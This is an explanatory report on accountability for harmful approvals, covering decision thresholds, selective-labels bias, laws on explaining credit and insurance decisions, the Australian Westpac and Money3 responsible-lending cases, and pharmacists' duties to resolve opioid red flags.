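# Accountability for harmful approvals by AI systems

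## Harmful approvals, harmful refusals and why the first are harder to see

Banks decide whether to lend, pharmacists whether to dispense a drug, governments whether to license an export, and computer systems whether to let a program run a command. In each case one party makes a request and another, the approver, grants or refuses it. The approver can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. When an approver grants a request it should have refused, accountability for harmful approvals concerns which checks it was required to make before answering, what it had to record, and who bears the loss.

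Suppose a lender's software approves a $10,000 loan for a man who entered a monthly income of $4,000. The payslip he uploaded shows $1,900, but the software doesn't compare the two figures. The money arrives that afternoon, and he is glad to have it. Fourteen months later he stops paying, and the lender takes the car that secured the loan. The lender has made a false approval, which means it approved a request that it should have refused or held until it knew more.

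An approver makes a false refusal when it denies a request it should have granted. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) describes a November 2023 lawsuit that accused the American insurer UnitedHealthcare of using AI to deny claims. If the insurer denied coverage it owed a patient, that was a false refusal, and the patient knew of the denial as soon as the letter came.

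Error and fault are separate. A pharmacist who fills a perfectly forged prescription has made a false approval but may have done nothing wrong. A lender that skips every check has behaved badly even if the borrower repays and the approval turns out to be correct.

The law can respond to either a faulty process or a harmful outcome. A process duty is a legal duty to make certain checks before approving. The lender in the example breaks such a duty by paying out without looking at the payslip, even if the man repays every instalment. An outcome duty is a legal duty not to approve a certain kind of harmful request, or to pay when an approval causes harm. Careful checking may not be a defence.

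An inspector can enforce a process duty by checking the files, years before any harm appears, but an approver can satisfy it by completing the required steps without properly assessing the case. An outcome duty gives the approver a motive to find checks that work, but it depends on somebody discovering the harm and tracing it to the approval. It can also make refusal the safe answer in every doubtful case. Responsible-lending rules, the first body of law examined below, rely heavily on process duties.

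A process duty also needs evidence. An approval record contains the request, the evidence the approver consulted, the rule it applied, its reasons and who had authority to approve. For the loan, that would mean the application, the payslip (if the lender consulted it), the affordability rule, the reasons for the decision, and the name of the officer or the version of the software that had authority to grant it. Without such a record, an inspector cannot tell whether the lender made a check or skipped it. A later section covers what an AI agent's logs should contain.

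### When a yes is worth the risk

No approver can avoid both errors, so it needs a way to trade one against the other. For a single decision the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, H the harm from a false approval, and B the benefit lost by a false refusal, with H and B in the same unit. Saying yes costs H with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. Saying no costs B whenever the request was harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B. Approval is the better answer when

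pH < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p < B/(B + H).

If B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the approver should approve a request only if the chance of harm is below 1%. With the same benefit and H = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The approver should therefore approve a request with a 5% chance of harm when H is 4 and refuse it when H is 99. Refusal has an expected loss of 0.95 in both cases, while approval has an expected loss of 0.20 when H is 4 and 4.95 when H is 99.

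Under the stricter threshold, an approver refuses all requests at that 5% level, though on average 19 of every 20 are harmless. It therefore makes 19 false refusals to stop one false approval. This is justified under the rule because 19 lost units are fewer than 99. But each of the 19 applicants still loses something real and has a fair complaint, even if the policy is right on average.

Often the approver can also find out more before deciding. If a check costs c in money and delay and settles whether the request is harmful, the approver loses c but avoids both errors. The check is therefore worthwhile when c is smaller than both pH and (1 − p)B. Its value peaks at BH/(B + H), at the threshold where approving and refusing have equal expected losses. With B = 1 and H = 99, that maximum is 0.99. For a request with a one in ten thousand chance of harm, the same check is worth about 0.01.

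That is an argument for targeting checks instead of spreading them evenly. Investigating every request in the same way would put most of the effort where it makes the least difference, and would delay people whose requests were never in doubt. Many of the rules in later sections target checks by using red flags, which are warning signs that the approver must investigate and resolve before saying yes. Escalation, which means passing the decision to a person or a more senior approver, is also a targeted check, but it has its own drawbacks.

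The formula counts H and B as losses to everyone, but an approver left to itself will count only the losses it bears. Suppose a harmful approval causes a loss of 99, of which the approver bears 4 and strangers bear the rest. If the approver loses the full benefit of 1 when it refuses a harmless request, its private threshold for refusing is a 20% chance of harm, when the right threshold is 1%. Given 1,000 requests that each carry a 5% chance of harm, it will approve them all, and about 50 will be harmful. The approver's own loss is then 200, compared with 950 if it had refused everything, so approving looks sound to the approver even though the total loss is 4,950.

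The distortion can also lead to too many refusals. An official who is blamed for a disaster but hears little about the applicants turned away might bear all 99 units of the harm and only a tenth of the lost benefit. The official's private threshold then drops to about 0.1%. If 1,000 requests each carry a 0.5% chance of harm, the official refuses them all, giving up 995 units of benefit to prevent 495 units of harm.

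Liability is one way to bring the approver's share of H closer to the whole, and appeals and complaints do something similar for B. Neither works unless somebody notices the error. The formula is only as good as the approver's estimate of p, which also has to come from errors that were noticed. Whoever sets the numbers must still decide how to weigh a stranger's injury against an applicant's convenience.

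### Who notices each error

A refused applicant learns of the decision at once, knows what he lost and usually knows whom to blame, while an approved applicant has what he asked for and no reason yet to object. The harm may come months later, as it can with a loan, or in another country, where a machine part licensed for a factory ends up in a weapon. It may also fall on someone who never dealt with the approver, such as a teenager who takes pills from a relative's prescription. That person may not know there was an approval, let alone which of several approvers gave it.

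This is the main reason to think false approvals are harder to see, but even for refusals it needs qualifying, because a person can notice an error and do nothing about it. Josh Becker, the California state senator who wrote the state's law on AI in health insurance, cited Kaiser Family Foundation figures, reported by West Hawaii Today, that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 98,000. The figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong, and many may have been correct or too small to fight over. But an insurer that judged its accuracy by the appeals it received would be relying on a tiny, self-selected sample.

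A second qualification is more serious, because in some fields harmful refusals are harder to see than harmful approvals. A lender finds out whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. It sees its false approvals as missed payments, but it can't tell which of the people it turned away would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where "label" means the recorded outcome from which a statistical model learns. In their example, bail, a court observes whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

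*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the outcome that would follow an approval, Z is 1 if the decision maker approved the case and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. When Z is 0, Y is 0 whatever the value of Y*. In lending, if Y* is 1 for a default, a recorded zero can mean either that the borrower repaid or that he never received a loan, and only Z distinguishes the two.

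Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, grants 800 and sees 40 defaults, a rate of 5%. It doesn't know how many of the 200 people it refused would have defaulted. Had it lent to everyone, the default rate would have been between 4% (40 in 1,000) and 24% (240 in 1,000), so it could have made anywhere from 0 to 200 false refusals. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range, because every new refusal adds another unknown.

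Credit analysts have long estimated the missing outcomes for refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference, which fits a model to the applicants who got loans, uses it to predict outcomes for those who did not, and treats the predictions as observed data. A variant also replaces the known outcomes with predictions, so both groups have smoothed estimates of risk. Either way, the analyst assumes that a refused applicant would have behaved like an accepted one with the same recorded details.

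There is good reason to doubt that assumption. A judge sees the defendant in the courtroom, and a loan officer may have heard something on the telephone that never reached the file. If such facts influenced the decision, refused and accepted applicants with identical files differ in a way the model cannot detect. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that in lending, the outcome exists only if the applicant also accepted the terms, and that applicants too act on private information. The 2026 paper recovers exact answers only if selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with identical files, and if every kind of case has some chance of selection. When a decision maker knows more than the file contains, the paper offers ranges for particular measures of loss.

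A lender could avoid the problem by granting a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse. If H is 4 times B, that experiment may be acceptable. If H is 99 times B, it is hard to defend, and nobody would propose filling a random share of opioid prescriptions that appear forged.

Which error stays hidden depends on who bears the harm. Lenders bear part of the loss from a bad loan, so their records reveal mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. In dispensing and exporting, the harm falls mostly on people other than the approver. A pharmacy's computer shows a filled prescription and a paid bill whether the patient recovered or sold the pills. Approvers in these fields don't see the outcomes of their refusals or of most of their approvals. If an AI system learned from such records, and the absence of reported harm was counted as success, it would learn its predecessors'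 mistaken approvals as examples of good decisions.

### Laws that ask for reasons when the answer is no

Giving people the reasons for a decision helps expose errors, because people who know the reasons can dispute them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, defends explanations because without them people cannot challenge decisions that are unfair, discriminatory or mistaken. This argument best fits applicants who were refused. Four prominent laws on such decisions also tend to focus on refusals, though several are worded more broadly.

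American credit law requires lenders to explain more when they refuse an applicant than when they approve one. The rule on notices is in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official commentary. It is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application, whether it approves, refuses or makes a counteroffer. For "adverse action", which includes a refusal, it must also send a consumer a written notice that either gives the specific reasons or states the right to ask for them. The reasons must name the principal factors that the lender actually scored or considered, so it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. To identify those factors, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's score on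 each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed.

An approval requires no such explanation. The commentary lets a lender give notice of approval by implication, simply by handing over the card or the money. The suggested method would work equally well for approvals, though Regulation B does not require lenders to use it for them. A lender could run the same comparison on the man with the $1,900 payslip to learn which factors led to his approval and how narrowly he qualified.

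Counteroffers don't fit neatly into this scheme. If an applicant asks for one loan and the lender offers another, the lender owes a notice of adverse action only if the applicant does not accept the offer. An applicant who accepts is owed no reasons, even if the substitute loan suits him worse than a refusal would have. The documents behind an approval may still survive, since the regulation has separate record-keeping rules, which the CFPB's commentary applies even to applications that the applicant expressly withdraws. But these documents don't amount to an approval record if nobody had to write down why they justified the loan.

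The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes: the rule no longer recognises claims based on a policy's unequal effects, it narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and it restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The list includes no change to the duty to give reasons for adverse action.

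Under *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A loan agreement binds the borrower, so this covers an automated grant of credit as well as an automated denial. But the drafters' examples, in the accompanying explanatory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 71 UK GDPR*, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

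Article 22 also does not explicitly address the reasons for a decision. According to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, it allows automated decisions in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, with safeguards that include a right to human intervention and a right to contest the result. On paper, a borrower could contest a loan that software granted him, but he would have to want to, and by then he may have spent the money. The article remains in force in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

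The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would clarify that the contract exception allows a company to fully automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. This would make it easier to automate both approvals and refusals. The draft is not law, and White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* on 22 October 2026 that the member states had settled their negotiating position but the European Parliament had not.

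Of the four, the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering harmful approvals. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except for one category. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers bad for their health, safety or fundamental rights.

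That test depends on the decision's effect on the person, as the person sees it, so it covers approvals as well as refusals. A borrower who believes that an automated approval damaged his health or his rights can ask for an explanation of it. But the lender owes no explanation until he asks, so the article does not oblige it to record its reasons at the time of the decision. The right is also limited to a person "subject to" the decision, and someone whom an approved applicant later injures is not obviously subject to it. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same gap, because it protects the person whom the decision concerns.

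artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which people can use the right, but that date follows the Act's original timetable, and EU legislators have since amended the Act. Parliament approved a package of simplifications in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval at the end of that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 86.

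California went further than requiring an explanation and reserved refusals for people. Its Senate Bill 1120 of 2024 governs utilisation review, in which a health insurer decides whether treatment is medically necessary. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), no AI system, algorithm or software tool may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must also rest on the patient's own records, not only on group data.

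That list of verbs omits "approve," although the bill uses the word elsewhere. The text of *California SB 1120* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, opens by covering any health plan that "reviews and approves, modifies, delays, or denies" requests. A California Assembly analysis describes the older law in similar terms, with a licensed professional who may approve, modify, delay or deny. DLA Piper also reports a provision that only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine medical necessity. A strict reader could apply that to approvals too, since an approval implies that the treatment is necessary. The express ban on software does not cover approvals. An insurer that let a program grant requests on its own and sent every doubtful case to a doctor would be outside the ban's wording, and a patient who had a needless operation after an automatic approval would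 have to rely on some other rule.

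## Lending: the duty to check before approving a loan

Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 sets out steps for approving a loan and penalties for skipping them. It covers credit that individuals take out for personal or household purposes, such as home loans, car loans and credit cards. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses lenders and can take them to court.

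### From inquiry to approval

The Federal Court judge McElwaine (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Money3 Loans Pty Ltd (No 3)*, set out the main provisions. A lender has to go through four steps, the first three of them within the 90 days before the contract:

1. Make reasonable inquiries about the borrower's finances and about the borrower's requirements and objectives for the loan.
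2. Take reasonable steps to verify the borrower's finances.
3. Assess whether the loan will be unsuitable. It is unsuitable if the borrower is likely to be unable to repay, or able to repay only with substantial hardship, or if the loan is likely not to meet the borrower's requirements or objectives.
4. Refuse the loan if it is unsuitable.

Lenders and lawyers sum this up by saying that a loan must be "not unsuitable". The double negative is deliberate, because a lender has to show only that the loan is unlikely to go wrong in one of these ways, not that it will do the borrower any good.

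The first three steps are process duties and the fourth is an outcome duty, and the two kinds carry separate penalties. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 209* (2019), which gives the regulator's reading of the Act, warns that a lender can make the required assessment and still break the ban on unsuitable loans.

Whether a lender has met the outcome duty depends on what was likely on the day the loan was signed, so a later default doesn't by itself prove a breach. But a lender can't protect itself by skipping the required checks, because the Act counts any information the lender would have had reason to believe if it had made them. A court can therefore treat an unread bank statement as if the lender had read it.

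The first two steps depend almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". The government can prescribe particular inquiries by regulation, but McElwaine noted that it had not done so. He borrowed a test from negligence law that weighs the size and probability of a risk against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of reducing it. This resembles the earlier rule that a check is worth making when it costs less than the error it prevents. Some products have firmer rules; according to ASIC's guide, a credit card lender must consider whether the borrower could repay the full limit within three years.

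### The borrower's copy and the lender's record

A borrower can also ask for the assessment in writing. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)*, a Federal Court judgment by Perram (2019), quotes the section that gives this right as it stood in 2013. If the borrower asks before signing, the lender must supply a copy before the borrower signs. The borrower can also ask up to seven years after signing. The lender then has seven business days to answer a request made in the first two years and 21 business days to answer a later one. It may not charge for the copy.

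The Australian right concerns approvals, unlike the American duty to give reasons for refusals, so the lender owes no copy of its assessment if the loan does not go ahead. Few laws let people see the reasoning behind an approval, and this one does so only if they ask.

The right to a copy of the assessment doesn't quite require the lender to write a record when it approves the loan. McElwaine rejected ASIC's argument that the lender's documents must specify the period of the assessment and its conclusion, because the duty to provide a written version arises only on request. Regulatory Guide 209 partly fills this gap by recommending that lenders keep records that let them show they complied. It includes a model assessment with headings for the borrower's details, requirements and objectives, financial position, the fit between product and requirements, and capacity to repay, but none for who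 approved the loan or under what authority. The guide is not binding, though a lender without the recommended records would have trouble proving what it checked.

### Westpac: approval by software

The largest test of these duties concerned software that conditionally approved 261,987 home loans made by the bank Westpac between December 2011 and March 2015. According to Perram, the software checked the answers on each application form against more than 200 rules, then conditionally approved the loan, referred it to a credit officer or refused it. After a conditional approval, the bank still had to value the property and verify the applicant's income.

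Two of the rules mattered in court. One sent an application to a credit officer if the applicant's declared living expenses came to more than 70% of verified monthly income. In this report's terms, high spending was a red flag and the response was escalation. The other calculated whether the applicant would have money left each month:

surplus = discounted income − (loan repayments + existing commitments + benchmark + buffer).

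The existing commitments included rent and other debts, and the buffer allowed for changes in interest rates. The benchmark was the Household Expenditure Measure (HEM), which researchers at the Melbourne Institute derive from a national survey of spending on more than 600 items. For each type of household they take the median spending on absolute basics, such as groceries, and add the 25th percentile of spending on less essential items, such as restaurant meals. In the September quarter of 2019 it came to $301 a week for a single person and $989 for a couple with three dependants. (All dollar amounts in this section are Australian.)

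So the surplus calculation used what a modest household would spend, regardless of what the applicant had declared. In about 20% of the loans, the declared expenses were higher than the benchmark. ASIC argued that Westpac had therefore never assessed these particular borrowers and had broken the law 261,987 times.

Perram dismissed the case in August 2019. He found that Westpac did use the declared expenses, in the 70% rule, and held that the Act does not prescribe how a lender must work out whether a borrower can repay. His example was a person who earns $4,000 a month after tax, spends $1,600, and wants a loan with repayments of $2,500, which would leave them $100 short. But $200 of the spending is on gym memberships, which the borrower can cancel. He reasoned that whether a loan is affordable depends on the least a person could live on, and that current spending is a poor guide to that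 amount.

This reasoning is more persuasive for a borrower who can cancel gym memberships than for one whose high spending goes on medicine or the care of a relative, as ASIC argued on appeal. The system could not tell the two apart unless another rule happened to send the application to a person.

ASIC's second complaint concerned 154,351 of the same loans, on which borrowers paid only interest for the first few years. Westpac calculated the repayments as if borrowers would repay principal from the start. On a $500,000 loan over 30 years at 6%, with five years of interest only, the borrower pays $2,500 a month at first and about $3,222 after that. Westpac would have tested the borrower against about $2,998. ASIC wanted the bank to use the higher figure, but Perram held that the bank could choose.

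Middleton, Gleeson and Lee (2020), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation*, dismissed ASIC's appeal. All three judges agreed about the interest-only loans, but they split two to one on living expenses. For the majority, Justice Gleeson held that a lender may choose its inquiries, its verification steps and how it uses the results, provided the inquiries and steps are reasonable and it actually assesses the particular borrower. Justice Lee added that a rule that carries penalties should be clear, and that this one did not specify which information a bank had to use.

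Justice Middleton would have found a breach. He saw the case as being about process, so it didn't matter whether the loans had turned out well. He reasoned that if a lender treats expenses as relevant, it has no excuse for ignoring part of what the borrower has declared, since that part will be decisive for some borrowers.

ASIC weakened its case the day before the hearing by dropping its claims that several named loans were unsuitable. This left it with no example of a borrower whom the software had harmed. Gleeson remarked that the algorithm had not demonstrably failed to do its job. That describes the evidence fairly, but it is not a finding that all 261,987 loans were affordable, which nobody had tried to prove. *ASIC concedes to Westpac responsible lending ruling* (Simpkins, 2020) reported that ASIC did not take the case to the High Court.

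### Money3: five loans, six borrowers

ASIC's next major case was against Money3, a car finance company that offered a "Micro Motor" loan of up to $8,000 for a used car. People whose only income was government benefits could apply. ASIC sued in May 2023 over five of these loans, made to six borrowers between May 2019 and February 2021. All six were unemployed and relied on welfare or child support. Fees and insurance added about $3,000 to each loan.

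Money3 required 90 days of bank data from every applicant. Its analysts checked the data for income, missed payments and undisclosed debts, but did not compare it with the living expenses on the application. They used a standard figure from an internal guide instead. McElwaine (2026) went through the discrepancies loan by loan in his later judgment on penalties, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Money3 Loans Pty Ltd (Penalty)*.

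| Borrower | Living expenses declared | Spending in the bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | $1,000 a month, plus $840 rent | $961 to $1,152 in seven days |
| Consumer 2 | $250 a week in one place, $1,172.88 a month in another | More than twice the monthly figure, from one account |
| Consumer 3 | $1,100 a month | $907 in the week before applying |
| Consumers 4 and 5 (one loan) | None, apart from rent | A regular pattern of large cash withdrawals |
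| Consumer 6 | $322.50 a week, plus $169.65 rent; the broker entered $1,250 a month | About $485 and $540 in two separate weeks |

Consumer 1's declared expenses and rent came to about $425 a week, less than half of what was leaving her account. The analyst allowed $200 a week for her living expenses and $50 for each dependant.

In September 2025 McElwaine found that Money3 had failed to make reasonable inquiries and to verify the borrowers' finances on all five loans. On the joint loan it had also assumed, without asking, that the borrowers wanted to finance a $995 application fee and $660 in brokerage. A rough comparison with data already in the file would have been enough, and neither expensive nor difficult. It counted against Money3 that it had instructed analysts to use bank statements in this way in its own staff guides and training slides.

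This reasoning is partly circular. When McElwaine weighed the risk against the cost of checking, he defined the risk as Money3 breaking the Act and measured it by the penalties for doing so. That makes a check reasonable partly because the law punishes lenders for not doing one. He could have reached the same result by weighing the harm an unaffordable loan does to a family on benefits.

McElwaine rejected all of ASIC's other claims, which were that Money3 had made no proper assessment, that the loans were unsuitable, and that the company had failed to train its staff or take reasonable steps to make them comply. For Consumer 1, ASIC had added up the bank debits to get average spending of $1,719 a week, against a regular welfare income of $942, and argued that she could not possibly afford another $107.61. But he held that a lender that fails to check may still have made an assessment, because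 the Act treats checking and assessing as separate duties. He also held that Money3 did not have to use the HEM, and gave no weight to ASIC's expert on that point, who had not explained how he reached his opinions.

Money3's lending manager said in an earlier examination that the company had set its standard figure for expenses by taking 75% of a minimum income. He then watched the company's losses and, if they stayed steady, took the figure to be about right. ASIC did not prove that the figure was arbitrary, but this method can detect only hardship that ends in missed payments. A mother who cuts back on food to keep up her repayments appears in the accounts as a good customer, even though the Act requires lenders to avoid "substantial hardship".

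### A breach with no proven harm

Money3 shows that a lender can breach its duties to inquire and verify even when nobody has proved that it made an unsuitable loan. Those duties apply before the lender decides whether to lend, and they carry their own penalties. The company argued that its penalty should be much smaller because its customers genuinely needed a car and no court had found their loans unsuitable. McElwaine treated the absence of proven loss as a reason neither to raise nor to lower the penalty.

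The maximum penalty was $53.1 million. ASIC asked for $4 million and Money3 proposed no more than $500,000. In April 2026 McElwaine set the penalty at $300,000 for each of four loans and $350,000 for a joint loan. The total was $1.55 million, or about 5% of the parent group's annual net profit. He accepted that Money3 had no earlier breaches and that ASIC had not shown a systemic failure, but four different analysts had made the same basic mistake.

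The $1.55 million penalty is very large compared with five loans of about $11,000. Spread over the 65,876 Micro Motor loans that Money3 financed between 2018 and 2025, however, it comes to about $24 a loan, excluding legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. If reading a bank statement properly costs more than that in staff time, the penalty alone gives a lender little financial reason to do it. ASIC argued that skipping the checks had saved Money3 time and money, but it offered no evidence, and McElwaine rejected the argument.

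The company's response also shows how a lender can reduce a required check to very little. Two months after losing the case, the group issued a new policy under which it would not verify discretionary expenses and would give most other expenses a "sense-check" against any bank statements supplied. McElwaine called the response inadequate because the policy did not set out how to do a sense-check. But he refused ASIC's request for an order that Money3 set up "appropriate systems", because the wording was too vague and the lender must decide for itself what is reasonable.

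### What this means for automated approval

The two cases are more consistent than their results suggest. Westpac was about the assessment, where the lender has wide freedom. ASIC won against Money3 on the earlier steps of inquiry and verification, which it had not contested in the Westpac case. McElwaine also pointed out that the Westpac judges were given no facts about any individual borrower.

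A lender may therefore let software approve loans, and may use a benchmark in the central calculation. It is at greater legal risk if the software has reliable evidence that contradicts the application but never compares the two, as in the opening example of the $1,900 payslip. McElwaine stressed that a human analyst could have made the comparison with little work. Software can make it with almost none, so his reasoning should apply more strongly to an automated lender, although neither case decided this.

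The standard can also rise. ASIC expects what counts as "reasonable" to change as the industry adopts new tools, such as open banking, which lets customers share their account data directly with a lender. Lenders may be expected to make checks that once took a clerk too long if a machine can do them in seconds. The controlled experiments described later address whether AI models do such checks well.

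### The objection from access to credit

Lenders object that extensive checks deny credit to the people with the fewest alternatives. An hour of checking adds little to the cost of a $500,000 mortgage but may eliminate the profit on an $8,000 loan. ASIC's *Federal Court orders Money3 to pay $1.55 million penalty* (2026) acknowledged that much of Money3's business is with people who cannot get an ordinary bank loan. If Money3 rejects them, they may go without a car or borrow from a worse lender.

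The Act's drafters accepted part of this. ASIC's guide quotes their aim of balancing fewer unsuitable loans against the widest access to credit for people who want it and can service it. McElwaine answered that the Act requires only what is reasonable, so a lender need not make every possible inquiry or remove every risk. He agreed that the modest size of the loans was relevant, but so was the borrowers' poverty, which made a mistake more dangerous for them.

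That answers the objection legally, and in this case the missing check would have been easy to do. But it doesn't show how many good borrowers lose access to credit when every lender in a market has to check more carefully. A later section examines better evidence on that question, from the American rule that lenders must establish a borrower's ability to repay a mortgage.

### The European duty

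The EU's revised consumer credit directive, Directive 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Article 18 requires lenders to assess creditworthiness thoroughly before the contract is made, in the consumer's interest. They must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other circumstances, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan, and must verify it appropriately. Like Australian law, the directive also restricts approval itself. The lender may grant the credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations.

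The directive requires more record-keeping than the Australian Act. Lenders must document and keep their assessment procedures and the information they used, whether or not a borrower asks. An inspector could then compare a loan file with the procedure the lender was supposed to follow.

If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can also demand human intervention. This means a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right is wider than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies even when the decision isn't solely automated. Its wording covers approvals as well as refusals, but it too depends on the consumer asking.

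The directive required member states to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, though agreements already running on that date largely stay under the 2008 directive. Borrowers' rights depend on the national law each country has enacted to implement the directive. As of early December 2026, the rules are about two weeks old, which is too new to tell from loans made under them whether they prevent harm.

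### How common are bad approvals?

Court cases can't establish an error rate. Money3 pointed out that it had made 11,801 Micro Motor loans in 2019 and 8,769 in 2021, and that ASIC had proved breaches in only five. That is about one loan in 4,000, but the court never examined the others. It would be just as misleading to infer a rate from the five loans the court did examine, all of which had failed the same check. ASIC brought the case after complaints, according to its *Court delivers ruling in Money3 responsible lending case* (2025), so these files were unlikely to be typical.

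Complaints also arrive late and from only some of those affected. Almost seven years passed between the first of the five loans and the penalty. The Westpac case covered far more loans but provides even less evidence of how many went wrong, because ASIC had withdrawn all its allegations about individual borrowers.

An auditor could get a better estimate from a random sample. If 20 of 400 sampled files lacked a required check, the rate for all the lender's loans would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. That would still be the rate of missed checks, not unaffordable loans. To count unaffordable loans, someone would have to find out how the borrowers were living while they repaid.

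## Dispensing: the pharmacist's duty to resolve warning signs

A lender usually decides on a loan alone. When an American patient needs an opioid painkiller, two professionals have to say yes: the doctor who writes the prescription and the pharmacist who fills it. Opioids are "controlled substances", drugs that federal law restricts because people misuse them or sell them on. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers every pharmacy that dispenses them and can revoke the registration. (Dollar amounts in this section are American.)

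### Corresponding responsibility

Under the federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR, 2026, text as of August), a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, "but a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". Both the person who knowingly fills an invalid prescription and the person who wrote it face penalties.

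A pharmacist therefore can't justify filling a prescription just by saying that a doctor approved it. The pharmacy chain CVS made a similar argument when the federal government sued it in December 2024. Its spokeswoman told Fortune (2024) that every prescription in question was written by a practitioner the government itself had licensed to do so. The argument has some merit, since the doctor, unlike the pharmacist, has examined the patient.

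A second approver helps only if it judges for itself. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist would each stop 80% of improper requests. If they decide independently, 4 in 100 improper requests get through, but if the pharmacist always trusts the doctor, 20 do. At a "pill mill", a practice that sells prescriptions to anyone who pays, the doctor stops none and the pharmacist is the only check.

### From red flag to record

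A man hands a pharmacist prescriptions for oxycodone (an opioid), alprazolam (a benzodiazepine, or sedative for anxiety) and carisoprodol (a muscle relaxant). Investigators call this combination the "trinity". Opioids and benzodiazepines both slow breathing, so together they can cause coma or death, and people who misuse drugs often seek all three. But the man may have an injured back, muscle spasms and panic attacks, and his doctor may have considered the risk carefully.

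The combination is a red flag. *Prescribing Red Flags* (Houck, 2025) lists others that the government relied on in its case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens: early refills, very high doses, several prescribers or pharmacies at once, long journeys, and cash payments by patients who use insurance for their other drugs. Another is a doctor prescribing the same drug in the same quantity to many people, which is hard to see from a single prescription.

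A pharmacist who sees a red flag must find out more before deciding whether to fill the prescription. She can compare the drugs with the diagnosis, check what the pharmacy has already dispensed to this patient or on this doctor's prescriptions, and call the doctor. She can also search the state's prescription monitoring database, which shows controlled drugs dispensed by other pharmacies. (A later section covers what happened when states made that search compulsory.) If the doctor explains that the carisoprodol is for two weeks after a strain, and the database shows nothing unexpected, she can fill all three prescriptions. If the database shows that another pharmacy dispensed the same drugs last week, she should refuse.

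The pharmacist then writes down what she did. A useful note would include the evidence, the reason and the name of the person who decided: "Called Dr Lee, 2.15 pm. Carisoprodol for two weeks only, back strain. Database clear. Filled, J. Ortiz." In an earlier case against Coconut Grove Pharmacy, the DEA rejected a note that read only "verified".

The DEA developed these steps, which are not in the regulation, in decisions against individual pharmacies. One of those decisions shows how important the last step can be.

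### The order against Neumann's Pharmacy

The DEA revoked the registration of Neumann's Pharmacy in Tallulah, Louisiana, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025) on 23 January. Laura Neumann, its owner and chief pharmacist, had filled prescriptions with red flags for three patients. None of them took the full trinity of an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant, but all three took combinations that can suppress breathing. At the hearing she gave an explanation for each, but she had not recorded those explanations in her files.

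| Patient and red flag | Neumann's explanation | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| C.E.: an opioid with a benzodiazepine | Diagnosis codes, and talks with the patient about his pain and anxiety | No note of the talks |
| J.H.R.: an opioid with a benzodiazepine, monthly from 2020 to 2022 | The doctor had justified the combination in 2015 | Short codes on three prescriptions from 2015, nothing for 2020 to 2022 |
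| J.H.R.: paid for controlled drugs without insurance | She had lost her job and her insurance | No note, and payment codes suggesting that insurance still covered her other drugs |
| S.W.: a benzodiazepine with three versions of one sedative, one of them containing codeine | She alternated the three for different headaches | No note |

The second approver was hardly independent of the first, since many of the prescriptions came from Neumann's father, a doctor. He had also prescribed controlled drugs for her, and her pharmacy filled those too, although Louisiana law forbids doctors to prescribe such drugs for their children except in an emergency.

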